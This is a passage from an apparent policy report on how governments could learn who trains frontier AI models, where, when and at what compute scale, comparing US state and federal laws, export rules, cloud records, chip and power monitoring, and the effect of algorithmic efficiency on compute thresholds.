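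Registration applies from January 1, 2027, to frontier developers whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that the state opened the portal for this on November 10. The recipient is a new office called DIGIT, within the state's Department of Financial Services. New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) lists what a company must file:

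- its identity and every name under which it does business;
- the address of its headquarters and of each office in New York;
- its main owners, including anyone with 5 percent or more of a privately held company;
- three people whom officials can contact.

The filing gives officials someone to call in an emergency, but it doesn't identify the data centers the company uses. It covers only office addresses, so a company with 50,000 chips in Texas and a sales office in Manhattan would have to list only its headquarters and the sales office. Companies also don't have to file again for each new run. They renew every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model or the filed information changes. A laboratory doing back-to-back three-month runs could complete eight between renewals.

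A company's first filing shows that it has become a large frontier developer, but that filing may come late. The Act covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, so a newcomer that trained its first frontier model in another state might not have to register until it offered the model to New Yorkers.

The report that accompanies a release doesn't fill the gap either. It must include the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, and large developers must add a summary of their risk assessments, but it doesn't have to include training dates, compute or location. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* notes that large developers must also send DIGIT a summary of the risks from using their own models internally within 30 days of the end of each quarter. These summaries might mention a new run, but the Act doesn't require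 them to.

DIGIT may be able to require more information without a new law. Under the Act, the registration statement must contain all the information DIGIT requires, and DIGIT may also consider additional reporting to promote safety and transparency. A requirement to list large clusters and planned runs would arguably fit both provisions. A company might reply that the legislature gave a specific list and meant it to be the main content, so it is hard to say how far this power extends until DIGIT uses it.

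Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), another law firm's summary, says it closely tracks the definitions, thresholds and structure of the other two. The law's main additions are a yearly audit by an independent outside firm, stronger duties on internal reporting by whistleblowers, and a ban on local AI rules. According to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026), companies send risk summaries to the state's emergency management agency and incident reports to both that agency and the attorney general. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* says many of its main duties begin only in 2028. None of these summaries describes a requirement to notify the state of individual training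 runs. An auditor might see training records while checking whether a company follows its own framework, but that would not tell the state that a run is about to start.

Dividing developers by revenue also creates a gap. New York originally used compute to decide which developers were large. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the legislature replaced this test with one based on revenue, which brought the law closer to California's. A revenue test is easy to check and exempts small firms, but it also exempts a laboratory that has raised billions of dollars from investors and sells almost nothing. Such a company could train a model with well over 10^26 FLOP without registering in New York, and it would not have to publish a transparency report if it never released the model.

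### The proposed federal registry

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a House bill, would create a similar registry at the Commerce Department. It defines a frontier model by a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and sorts developers by their revenue and AI development spending over the previous three years. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion, while a "very large" developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) instead describes the bill's obligations as depending on what a system can do.

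The spending test resembles Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to regulate companies by what they spend on AI, and it would cover some laboratories that New York does not. A start-up that had spent $2 billion and earned $100 million over three years would have to register with Commerce but not with New York. A start-up with no revenue would not have to register with either, because the bill also requires a company to pass the revenue test.

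Large developers would file almost the same information as in New York, but every year. Once the system was running, a company would have 90 days to file after it first qualified as large, which is about as long as it takes to train a new leading model. The penalty for having no current statement would be $10,000 a day, compared with $1,000 a day in New York. A full year of penalties would total $3.65 million, compared with $365,000 in New York, and both amounts are small for a company spending billions. Compliance is likely to depend more on the embarrassment of being caught and on the rule that an unregistered developer may not develop or operate a frontier model.

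The missing locations matter more here than in New York because this bill, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. The registry would give the Secretary a contact, but if that person did not cooperate, officials would have to find out from another source which data centers the order affected. Very large developers would also have to employ licensed outside experts with access to unredacted records. Those experts could probably learn the location of a run within a day, but their regular reports to the government would cover how well the company manages risk.

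The bill is not law and may never become law in this form. Saxena reports that its sponsors introduced it on July 23 and that by mid-September it was waiting for a hearing in the Energy and Commerce Committee. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the bill will expire and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

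One of the reported changes could affect training-run visibility, although it does not mention training runs. The July version would stop states from imposing their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on frontier developers. That would take away most of DIGIT's chance to require notices of training runs by regulation. The rewritten version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, so New York could still go further. The rewritten version would also add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build their successors, which is closer to what Chan and colleagues ask for than a list of runs would be.

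Here is how the regimes compare on the four facts about a run.

| Regime | Status in December 2026 | Recipient | Who trains | Where | When | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Revoked January 2025 | Commerce Department | Yes | Yes, for large clusters | Yes, including plans | Above 10^26 FLOP; capacity of clusters |
| 2024 quarterly rule | Never adopted | Commerce Department | Yes | Yes, for large clusters | Yes, six months ahead | Same thresholds |
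| EU AI Act | In force | European Commission | Yes | No | Within two weeks | Above 10^25 FLOP; total on request |
| California SB 53 | In force | Office of Emergency Services | Only through published documents | No | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | DIGIT | Large developers | Office addresses only | No | Only that the developer is above 10^26 FLOP |
| Illinois SB 315 | In force from January 2027, many duties from 2028 | Emergency management agency | Only through published documents | Apparently not | Apparently not | Apparently not |
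| FRONTIER Act | In committee | Commerce Department | Large developers | Office addresses only | No | Only that the developer is above 10^26 FLOP |

American law in December 2026 therefore uses compute mostly to decide who is covered. The RAISE Act and SB 53 may be better than compute reporting, but they are not examples of it, because a government would not learn from them that a large run had begun. Commerce issued an export rule in November about Chinese developers renting restricted chips through overseas data centers, but that rule does not create a general duty to report training at home. Among the laws in force, only the EU's requires a notice because a particular model crosses a compute threshold.

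### What governments did with the reports

The case for visibility assumes that officials use what they learn, and there is very little public evidence on whether they do. Boak (2024) reported in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*, at the end of January 2024, that the Biden administration was about to put the order's reporting duty into effect. Companies would have to give the Commerce Department important information, including safety test results, but the tests did not yet have to follow a common standard. Boak also reported that agencies were hiring more AI experts and data scientists. There seems to be no public account of what Commerce then received, who read it, or whether it changed a decision.

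That silence is weak evidence that the reports were useless. They contained trade secrets, and an official who used one well would have had no reason to announce it. There may also have been little to report, since the duty lapsed in January 2025, before most of the runs it was designed to cover. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, written after the Illinois law passed in 2026, says that only a handful of models had exceeded 10^26 FLOP even by then, and cites a projection of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

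California is the best place to look for newer evidence because its law has been in force for most of a year. Ziosi and colleagues reviewed it in November for the Carnegie Endowment, a policy research organization. Their paper, *Trust but Verify* (2026), describes the law as a way to produce evidence for later policy. Companies, which have most of the expertise, design and disclose their own safety practices, and public bodies check their claims. This is a reasonable way to address the risk that governments act too early on bad information or too late on good information.

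The review is mostly a guide to decisions that California still has to make, such as how much detail to require in the companies' frameworks and how to sort incident reports so that the serious ones get attention. Ziosi and colleagues say that California must ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents and build up its capacity to evaluate AI systems. The summary of their findings gives no example of a company's report leading officials to do something different. The clearest effect in it is that New York and Illinois adopted similar laws, which they could have done without anyone reading the reports. Some of the review's writers have since moved to organizations with a direct interest in the subject, one to the California office that receives the reports and another to Anthropic.

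California's emergency office must start publishing anonymous yearly summaries of incidents in 2027, and DIGIT must do so in 2028. Those summaries may show whether incident reporting works. They will provide little evidence on the perhaps more relevant question of whether officials can use advance notice of training, because neither state collects it.

DIGIT hired its first full-time employee in September, a little over three months before New York's law was due to take effect (Spangler 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The state attorney general has since announced an AI enforcement unit, and a new research center at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review the companies' frameworks. The center is meant to test AI systems independently, but Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* reports that it can study only what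 companies disclose publicly, which leaves out unreleased models. IFP thinks the federal testing body needs at least 184 staff. DIGIT has a narrower job, and it could grow quickly because the Act lets it charge its costs to the companies it oversees. Still, if a report is useful only when someone can understand it and act on it, reports to New York would have been almost useless until very recently.

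### Sharing information before and during training

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen AI companies promised to assess the risks of their models at every stage, including before and during training where appropriate. They also promised to give trusted bodies, such as their home governments, details too sensitive to publish. The commitments are voluntary and don't specify what information the companies should send. Belfield's paper proposes what to include.

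His list for a company about to begin a frontier run includes the expected start and end dates, the expected compute in FLOP, and the location, owner, power source and total capacity of the clusters. From these a government would know who is training, where, when and on what scale, which the American order's two duties also covered. The company would also describe its training data, the capabilities it expects, its security measures, and its plan for monitoring the model for surprises during training. It would name the teams that will test the model and say how many weeks they will have.

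Belfield's most convincing argument for reporting is that it gives others time to prepare. Early notice helps outside testers plan, and it lets a cyber-defense agency help protect a cluster while it holds a valuable unfinished model. He also hopes that schools, police forces and job-retraining services would use the notice to prepare, which seems optimistic. A school can learn almost nothing about how a model will affect homework from a start date and a FLOP figure, and three months is not long to redesign a retraining program.

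The first of three objections Belfield considers is that reporting would burden companies. He thinks the burden would be small, because a company planning an expensive run already knows when and where it will happen. This is persuasive for dates, compute and location. Forecasting capabilities takes more work, and the forecasts are more likely to be wrong, although companies that keep the commitments they made in Seoul should be making them anyway.

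Commercial secrecy is a more serious objection. A competitor that learns the dates and scale of a run can estimate its cost, guess when the model will appear and rush out a rival product. Belfield would weigh this risk against the public benefit in each case and let companies give the most sensitive items only to governments. Confidential notice brings most of the benefit of training-run visibility, since officials can arrange tests or prepare emergency orders without the public knowing the dates.

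The remaining objection is that publishing a site's location could attract spies or saboteurs. Belfield replies that the largest sites are becoming impossible to hide, and that a one-gigawatt cluster makes economic sense only for frontier training, so its purpose will be obvious. The first claim is right, but the second is doubtful, because serving a popular model to hundreds of millions of people also takes enormous amounts of hardware, and a company can switch a site between the two uses. An observer who sees a huge data center therefore knows only that training might be happening there.

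Belfield's most practical idea is to compare the reported items with one another. Dates, compute, the amount of data and expected capability should be roughly in proportion, and a mismatch would give officials a specific question to ask. Suppose a developer reports a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP on a cluster with a peak of 10^20 FLOP per second. At 40 percent of that peak, the run should take about 58 days. If the developer has booked the whole cluster for 120 days, the cluster could perform about 4 × 10^26 FLOP at the same rate, twice the reported figure. The explanation may be innocent, such as a planned second phase or time set aside for failures, and officials could probably settle the matter with a telephone call.

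A single notice before the run would not keep this check working, because developers restart runs, extend them when results are good and add unplanned reinforcement learning. The quarterly rule that Commerce proposed in 2024 would have caught many such changes, though with some delay. A simple alternative is to require an update whenever the expected compute or time to completion changes by more than, say, 25%.

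These comparisons can catch careless errors and clumsy lies, but a company that wanted to hide the size of a run could reduce the reported compute, duration and data in proportion, and the figures would still agree. Officials need figures from someone other than the developer to catch this.

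## Checking reports through cloud providers, chip records and data centers

When a developer rents chips from a cloud provider, the provider has a record of the rental. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments should use cloud providers as intermediaries, much as they use banks to catch money launderers. Banks must identify their customers, keep records and act on suspicious transfers. Cloud providers could do the same for customers who rent enough chips to train a frontier model, and they already collect much of the information for billing.

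### What a cloud provider can see

A cloud provider knows where its machines are and which account is using them, but it may not know who is behind the account. Know-your-customer checks require the provider to establish who its customers are and who owns them. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware by how close they are to practical use. Ansari considers customer checks straightforward for a single provider but harder to coordinate across several. If a customer uses several providers, each provider's records show only part of its computing use.

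Billing records also show roughly how much compute a customer used. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second, or 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP per hour. At 40 percent of that speed, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours. But the bill doesn't show what percentage of peak speed the chips reached. The same chip-hours would produce 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP at 30 percent, which is below the American threshold, and 1.25 × 10^26 at 50 percent, which is above it. Data on how busy the chips were would narrow the range.

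Even the rough figure would expose a developer that halved its reported compute, duration and data together, because its bill would still show twice the chip-hours expected from its report. Ansari also describes a proposal for providers to count each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning when the total reaches set fractions of a threshold. A customer training on 100,000 H100s would reach half of 10^26 FLOP after about two weeks and the full amount about two weeks later.

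A provider can look at patterns of activity to find out what the chips are doing. Training keeps many chips working in step for weeks, with heavy traffic between them, while activity during inference rises and falls with demand. Ansari reports that software trained on records from an MIT computing cluster identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs. The software used signals such as power consumption, network traffic and chip activity.

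Even at that accuracy, most flags could be false if large training runs are rare. Suppose the software is right 95 percent of the time about every kind of work, and 10 of every 1,000 jobs are large training runs. It would flag nine or ten of those, along with about 50 other jobs, so roughly five flags in six would be false. A provider could avoid most of these errors by checking only customers who use thousands of chips for weeks. But nobody has systematically tested the method on customers who try to disguise their work, so it is better at confirming honest reports than catching false ones.

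Heim and colleagues concede that a provider can't verify what data a customer trained on, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, without access to its code and data. A more basic problem is that some leading developers own their data centers or have exclusive partnerships with the companies that do. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to in-house computing, so that a company couldn't avoid them by saying it has no customers. This would close the legal gap, but officials would again be relying on the developer for the records.

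Provider records also show work only after it has started, unless the provider has to check something beforehand. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a system that would give officials advance notice. A developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the provider would confirm the notice before granting access to the hardware. The board considers this technically feasible but sets aside the political difficulties.

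No American law requires these checks for domestic training. Biden's 2023 order told cloud providers to identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues wanted providers to keep similar records on domestic customers working at frontier scale. Customer checks have instead returned through export controls. A rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026 lets certain chips go to China only if the recipient screens its own customers to prevent unauthorized remote access. In November, the Commerce Department applied customer screening much more widely.

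### The November 2026 export rule

The United States restricts sales of its most advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company could rent time on the same chips in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is meant to stop this. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to an overseas data center if they know it provides, or will provide, more than a certain amount of computing power to companies from restricted countries. A company counts if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran.

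The Bureau announced the rule on November 15 and filed it for public inspection the next day. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the rule was published and took effect on November 19, although The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reported that it took effect immediately. Because it is an interim rule, it applies while the Bureau takes public comments, which are due by January 19, 2027. Data centers that already serve restricted companies above the threshold have until February 17, 90 days after the effective date, to get a license if they want to continue.

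The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the Bureau's measure of computing power. A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP

and 12 million TPP is about 760 chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's rounder figure of 750. Because TPP counts bits as well as speed, an H100 scores the same with 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, which avoids the ambiguity in the 2023 order's cluster threshold.

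For frontier training, 750 chips is very few. At 40 percent of top speed, they would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 FLOP. The order's cluster threshold was about 130 times higher, measured at 16-bit speed. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the new threshold notably low and notes that a Biden-era rule, which the Bureau never enforced, would have let companies export more than twice as much without a license. A low threshold makes sense for keeping chips from a rival country, because many modest customers can add up to a large amount of computing power, but it would be a poor way to identify the few runs that matter most in a takeoff.

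The rule adds up the computing power that restricted companies receive across "linked data centers", which are separate sites networked so that they can share work as a single resource. Two linked sites that each provide such companies with 450 H100s would together exceed the threshold, although neither would alone. A reporting law would need a similar provision, since developers can spread training over several sites.

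The rule's customer checks come closest to training-run visibility. Exporters must obtain information about the data center's checks on its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data center can't or won't provide enough information, the exporter is presumed to know that the use is prohibited. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule also covers a customer from an unrestricted country that is training a model for a Chinese company. To comply, a data center may have to ask what its customers are doing as well as who they are.

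But most of this information goes to exporters, who have to keep it and be able to produce it. The government routinely sees only what is in license applications and certain other filings. The rule doesn't require anyone to report a run's start date or total FLOP. It does test whether data centers around the world can identify their customers' owners, but after a few weeks there are no results yet.

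The rule may also be legally vulnerable. According to WilmerHale, the Bureau used to advise that export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity as a service, and the Bureau supported a bill to give it power over remote access. The House passed a bill for that purpose, but Congress has not enacted it. If a court ruled that the Bureau had exceeded its authority, some or all of the new checks could disappear.

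### Following the chips

Chip sales leave records whether or not the buyer reports a training run. The November rule adds to these records for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on to prohibited users. Exporters need a license for those countries unless the recipient is American or has an American parent company, in which case they must send the Bureau monthly reports instead. According to National Law Review (2026), the reports must identify the parties and their parent companies, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. Officials could learn in early April, for example, that 20,000 chips had left for a data center in Malaysia in March.

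From this they could work out how much computing power the site was gaining and who was supposed to have it. They couldn't tell whether the chips stayed there or how the owner used them. The Korea Times describes one example, in which US officials suspect Megaspeed of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. The Singapore-based company provides computing power to Chinese customers from data centers in Southeast Asia. The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. Commerce agents also inspected Megaspeed's sites with the Singapore police, before the Justice Department took over the criminal case.

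The investigation was still open in November 2026, after at least 22 months. Criminal cases take longer than administrative checks because prosecutors have to prove intent, but the episode suggests that chip records are much better for reconstructing events than for following them as they happen. A two-year investigation could still lead to better controls in a slow takeoff, but in a takeoff lasting a few months it would end long after the decisions it was supposed to inform.

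A faster check would estimate the chip's distance from a trusted server. The server sends the chip a coded challenge and measures how long the answer takes. If the answer returns within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometers away, because light travels 3,000 kilometers in that time and the signal has to go there and back. A slow network can make the chip seem farther away than it is, but never closer.

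Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. Software versions could be ready fairly soon, but versions that resist determined tampering still need research. A 1,500-kilometer limit would be enough to distinguish Texas from China, but distinguishing Singapore from Malaysia would require a server much closer to the chip. Even knowing a chip's exact location wouldn't reveal who was renting it or why.

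### Satellite images and electricity

Large data centers are easier to find than individual chips, and private researchers already look for them. Epoch AI estimates the size of the largest AI sites from satellite images, building permits and company announcements. Cooling equipment is especially useful evidence because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, and much of the machinery that removes it stands outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. An analyst can count the cooling units, estimate how much heat they remove, and use that to estimate how much power the computers inside draw.

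Suppose this gives 125 megawatts for the computers. At Sastry and colleagues' figure of 25 megawatts for 20,000 H100s, the building would hold about 100,000 chips. Running at 40 percent of top speed, they could perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. Newer chips that did twice as much work per watt could perform about 6 × 10^26. Both totals are upper limits for a single run, because the company may have divided the site among several runs or used it to serve customers.

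Images of a data center show its location almost exactly. Permits and announcements usually identify the owner but not necessarily the tenant, and officials most need to know who is training when a cluster is rented. The main advantage of this method is that construction is visible many months before the first chip is switched on, so outsiders can warn of new capacity earlier than a report on a planned run would.

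Electricity records can show whether a site is busy. Ansari reports that BLOOM, a language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training. The cluster of 20,000 H100s would use about 600,000 kilowatt-hours a day, more than 160 times as much. A steady load on that scale rules out most ordinary businesses, but weather and climate simulations can look much the same as AI training. No published study measures how often analysts would mistake one for the other, and Ansari thinks regulators need that error rate before they base decisions on power data.

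Power data would be most useful when combined with chip records. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centers there will have to disclose both their AI chip imports and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA. If a site imported 20,000 chips but drew only enough power for 5,000, officials could ask where the other 15,000 were. They might be in storage until an electrical transformer arrives, or they might have left the country.

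### Verification built into the hardware

The most ambitious alternative to relying on records or outside observation is a chip that measures its own work and produces evidence that outsiders can trust. The H100 already counts operations, memory use and network traffic, so measuring is easier than making the measurements trustworthy. Ansari points out that Nvidia designed these counters for finding faults, and that someone could interfere with them through the software that controls the chip. The counters could support checks on cooperative companies, but they would be weak evidence against a company that wanted to cheat.

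A tamper-resistant meter is much further away. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop one, and that it would take four more years for enough of the world's chips to include it. If development started in December 2026, the meter would be in widespread use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Many forecasts plausibly put advanced AI two to eight years away, so the meter could easily arrive after the takeoff it was meant to monitor.

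Another approach relies on a protected area of the chip, where even the machine's owner can't secretly alter the computation. The chip can then sign a statement about what it ran. A developer could use this to prove, for example, that it had run a particular safety test, without revealing the model. The H100 has a version of this feature, but as of April 2026, according to Ansari, it did not support workloads spread across several chips, and a frontier run needs thousands. Nvidia has suggested that a later generation will remove this limit.

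Experts disagree about whether any of this could work between rival states. The UN board reports estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars, for production at scale, to impossibility. It also describes simpler devices that could be installed in existing data centers, such as power meters and network monitors that record attempts to tamper with them. These would measure how much electricity the chips used and how much data passed between them. Such measurements are good evidence of a large training run, but they couldn't show what the model was learning.

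Ansari thinks governments should not wait for a perfect device and proposes requiring only that tampering leave evidence, as it does with the seals that nuclear inspectors use. Inspectors are the most mature option because they can enter a building, count machines and compare serial numbers with sales records using existing methods. But inspections are labor-intensive, and an inspector who visits every three months sees a site on only four days a year.

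### What reports add to public information

For some models, anyone can calculate the training compute without a report or an inspection. Meta published the size of its largest Llama 3.1 model, 405 billion parameters, and the amount of training text, 15.6 trillion tokens. The usual rule gives

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

which matches Meta's own figure. A report of the total would have told a government nothing new once the model was out.

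Training compute is harder to estimate for closed models. OpenAI did not publish the size of GPT-4 or the amount of text it learned from, so Epoch AI's estimate of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP relies on leaked, unconfirmed accounts of the hardware. These describe about 25,000 A100 chips running for 90 to 100 days at roughly a third of their top speed, and multiplying those figures gives a similar total. The details became public in mid-2023, almost a year after OpenAI had finished training the model.

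Outsiders probably don't have even this much for the closed frontier models of 2026. Estimating compute from parameters and tokens requires numbers that companies usually keep secret, and it misses the compute used for reinforcement learning. Estimating it from data centers requires guessing what share of each site a company used for one model. If that share could be anywhere from 20 to 80 percent, the estimate is uncertain by a factor of four before any other error. Such an estimate can show that a company could have passed 10^26 FLOP, but often not that a particular model did.

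| Evidence | Who | Where | How much | What for | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider's records | Customer, and its owners if the provider checks | Yes | Fairly close estimate | Usually distinguishes training from inference | Records exist; no general duty to share them |
| Chip sales records | Buyer | Declared destination | Capacity only | No | Partial |
| Chip location checks | No | Within a certain distance | No | No | Close to usable |
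| Satellite images and permits | Usually the owner, often not the tenant | Yes | Rough ceiling | No | In use |
| Electricity records | Account holder | Yes | Rough ceiling | Weak evidence | In use for rough estimates |
| Tamper-resistant chip meters | Only with a register of owners | Only with location checks | Yes | Partly | Years away |
| Published model details | Developer | Sometimes | Good for open models, poor for closed ones | Yes | After release |

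Without asking any AI developer, a government can therefore learn where the largest sites are, who owns most of them and roughly how much computing they can do. It needs the cloud provider to tell it who is renting a site. The developer has to report a run's start date, planned compute and purpose in advance, because no one else can measure a run before it begins. Ansari observes that American, European and British policies have all relied on companies' own compute figures, with no independent technical means of checking them.

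This changes the estimated value of reporting. In the earlier example, reports brought 5 units of benefit in a fast takeoff across several laboratories, mostly by giving officials a register of sites and owners for emergencies. If satellite images and sales records could already provide 3 of those units, reporting would add only 2, or 1 after subtracting its cost. A government could get more from reporting by asking about tenants, dates and purposes, which it can't see from outside, and using its own sources to check the rest.

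## How algorithmic efficiency changes what a threshold catches

Billing records and hardware checks can help confirm that a developer used more than 10^26 FLOP, but not whether 10^26 is still a sensible threshold. As budgets grow, more runs cross a fixed threshold, including many that are no longer unusually large. Meanwhile, training methods improve, so a capability that once required a reportable run eventually requires only a run below the threshold. Officials therefore receive more reports but learn less from them about which developers can build which capabilities.

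### Growing budgets bring in more models

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, put the number of publicly available models above 10^26 FLOP at 2 in April 2025, and the number above 10^25 at about 30. By the end of 2028, they expect 81 models above the higher threshold (90 percent range: 45 to 148) and 165 above the lower one (103 to 306).

The forecast starts with all the compute that companies use for AI, which it expects to grow about 4.1-fold a year. That rate is a weighted compromise between a detailed projection of 3.4 and a historical trend of 6.3, and the weights are admittedly subjective. The forecast assumes that 40 percent of the compute goes into training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent for release in 2027 and 2028. It then divides the training compute between larger and smaller models in the same way as in earlier years. In 2023,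 for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest one took about 90 percent of training compute.

The forecast leaves out models that companies never release, which a duty to report training runs would cover, and its database favors well-known models. Both gaps suggest that the true number will be higher, though any one government's list would omit models that companies train and offer only abroad. An office that only keeps a register could cope with 81 models by 2028, but it would struggle if it had to test each one, especially since Kumar and Manning expect more new models to cross the threshold every year.

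### How quickly a capability drops below the line

The effect of better methods takes one line of algebra. Suppose a capability costs 10^26 FLOP today, and the compute needed for it falls by a factor of g each year. After t years it costs 10^26 ÷ g^t. Setting that equal to 10^25 and solving for t gives

t = ln 10 ÷ ln g

*The Closing Window* cites estimates of g from 3 to 60. The table uses both ends of that range and three values in between. Its last column shows when a single H100 could complete the whole training run in a year, performing about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP at 40 percent of its top speed.

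| Yearly efficiency gain (g) | Time until 10^26 FLOP becomes 10^25 | Compute needed after two years | Time until one H100 could do it in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25 months | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 8.2 years |
| 6 | 15 months | 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 5.0 years |
| 9 | 13 months | 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP | 4.1 years |
| 16 | 10 months | 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 3.2 years |
| 60 | 7 months | 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP | 2.2 years |

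The last column shows where steady progress would lead, but it is not a forecast, because it assumes that one rate holds while the required compute falls nearly 8,000-fold. *The Closing Window* warns that governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Even Sastry and colleagues, who favor compute governance, accept that better hardware and software will weaken many of its mechanisms.

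Chips are also getting cheaper. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that the compute for a 10^26 FLOP run cost about $70 million, and they cite a finding that the amount of compute a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. If g is 6, algorithmic progress and cheaper chips together cut the cost of the same capability about 8.3-fold a year, to roughly $1 million after two years. Many small companies could afford that, and the run would be well below even the EU's threshold.

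### Why the estimates differ so much

Some of the first good measurements of algorithmic efficiency came from image recognition, because researchers could keep the task the same for years. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes a study that found the compute needed to match AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, fell by 97.7 percent in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. A later study with data up to 2022 found that the compute needed for image classification halved every nine months, or about 2.5-fold a year.

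Language models are harder to measure, since they do many different things and soon get top marks on any one test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get around this by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, on a single scale of capability. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared through other models that took both. They then assume that

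C = k × ln F + b

where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the method. To find k, they need models that differ in compute and in little else. They have enough data for only three such families, all of them generations of Meta's Llama, with four models each. The average k is 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rises by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability falls each year by a factor of

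e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

Twelve models are a small sample for this estimate. The first Llama family gives a yearly gain of a factor of 5, Llama 2 gives 4 and Llama 3.1 gives 20. With the uncertainty in each included, the range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50. Llama 3.1 gives the high figure because its capability rose less with compute, so better methods account for more of the industry's progress in the equation. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of that result but had no strong reason to exclude it.

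The answer also depends on which models are measured. When Ho and colleagues track the models with the most efficient methods for their time, rather than the most capable models, efficiency improves by a factor of 9 per year, with a range of 3 to 40. This figure is probably more relevant to a reporting threshold, because a company trying to match last year's best model can copy the most efficient methods available, while the leader has no one to copy. The follower can also train its model on a stronger model's answers (distillation), and so benefit from the compute used to train the stronger model. Ho and colleagues exclude distilled models because they want to measure the effect of the final training run alone. An estimate of how soon a follower could match the leader's model while staying below the threshold would need to include them, and would probably show a faster rate.

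The equation also treats an improvement as equally useful at every scale. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this may be wrong, but they didn't have enough data to test it properly. Suppose a new method is no better than the old one at 10^21 FLOP, but gains 10 percent more capability from each further tenfold increase in compute. A result that used to take 10^22 FLOP would now take 1.2 times less, and one that used to take 10^26 would take 2.8 times less. A study of small models would miss most of that gain. The compute needed for a capability would also fall below the threshold more slowly than the table suggests, because each new improvement of this kind would save less as the required run got smaller.

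Some of the gap between 3 and 60 probably comes from measuring different things. A rate of 6 is a reasonable working figure for better methods alone, but it may be too low for followers who can learn from a stronger model.

### Hooker's objection and the first-filter reply

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) calls current thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker, who headed Cohere For AI, the research arm of an AI company, points to small models that beat much larger ones. A version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters outperforms Falcon with 180 billion, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM despite having only 4.5 percent as many parameters. She also finds that no government has justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over some other number, and that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which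 scale.

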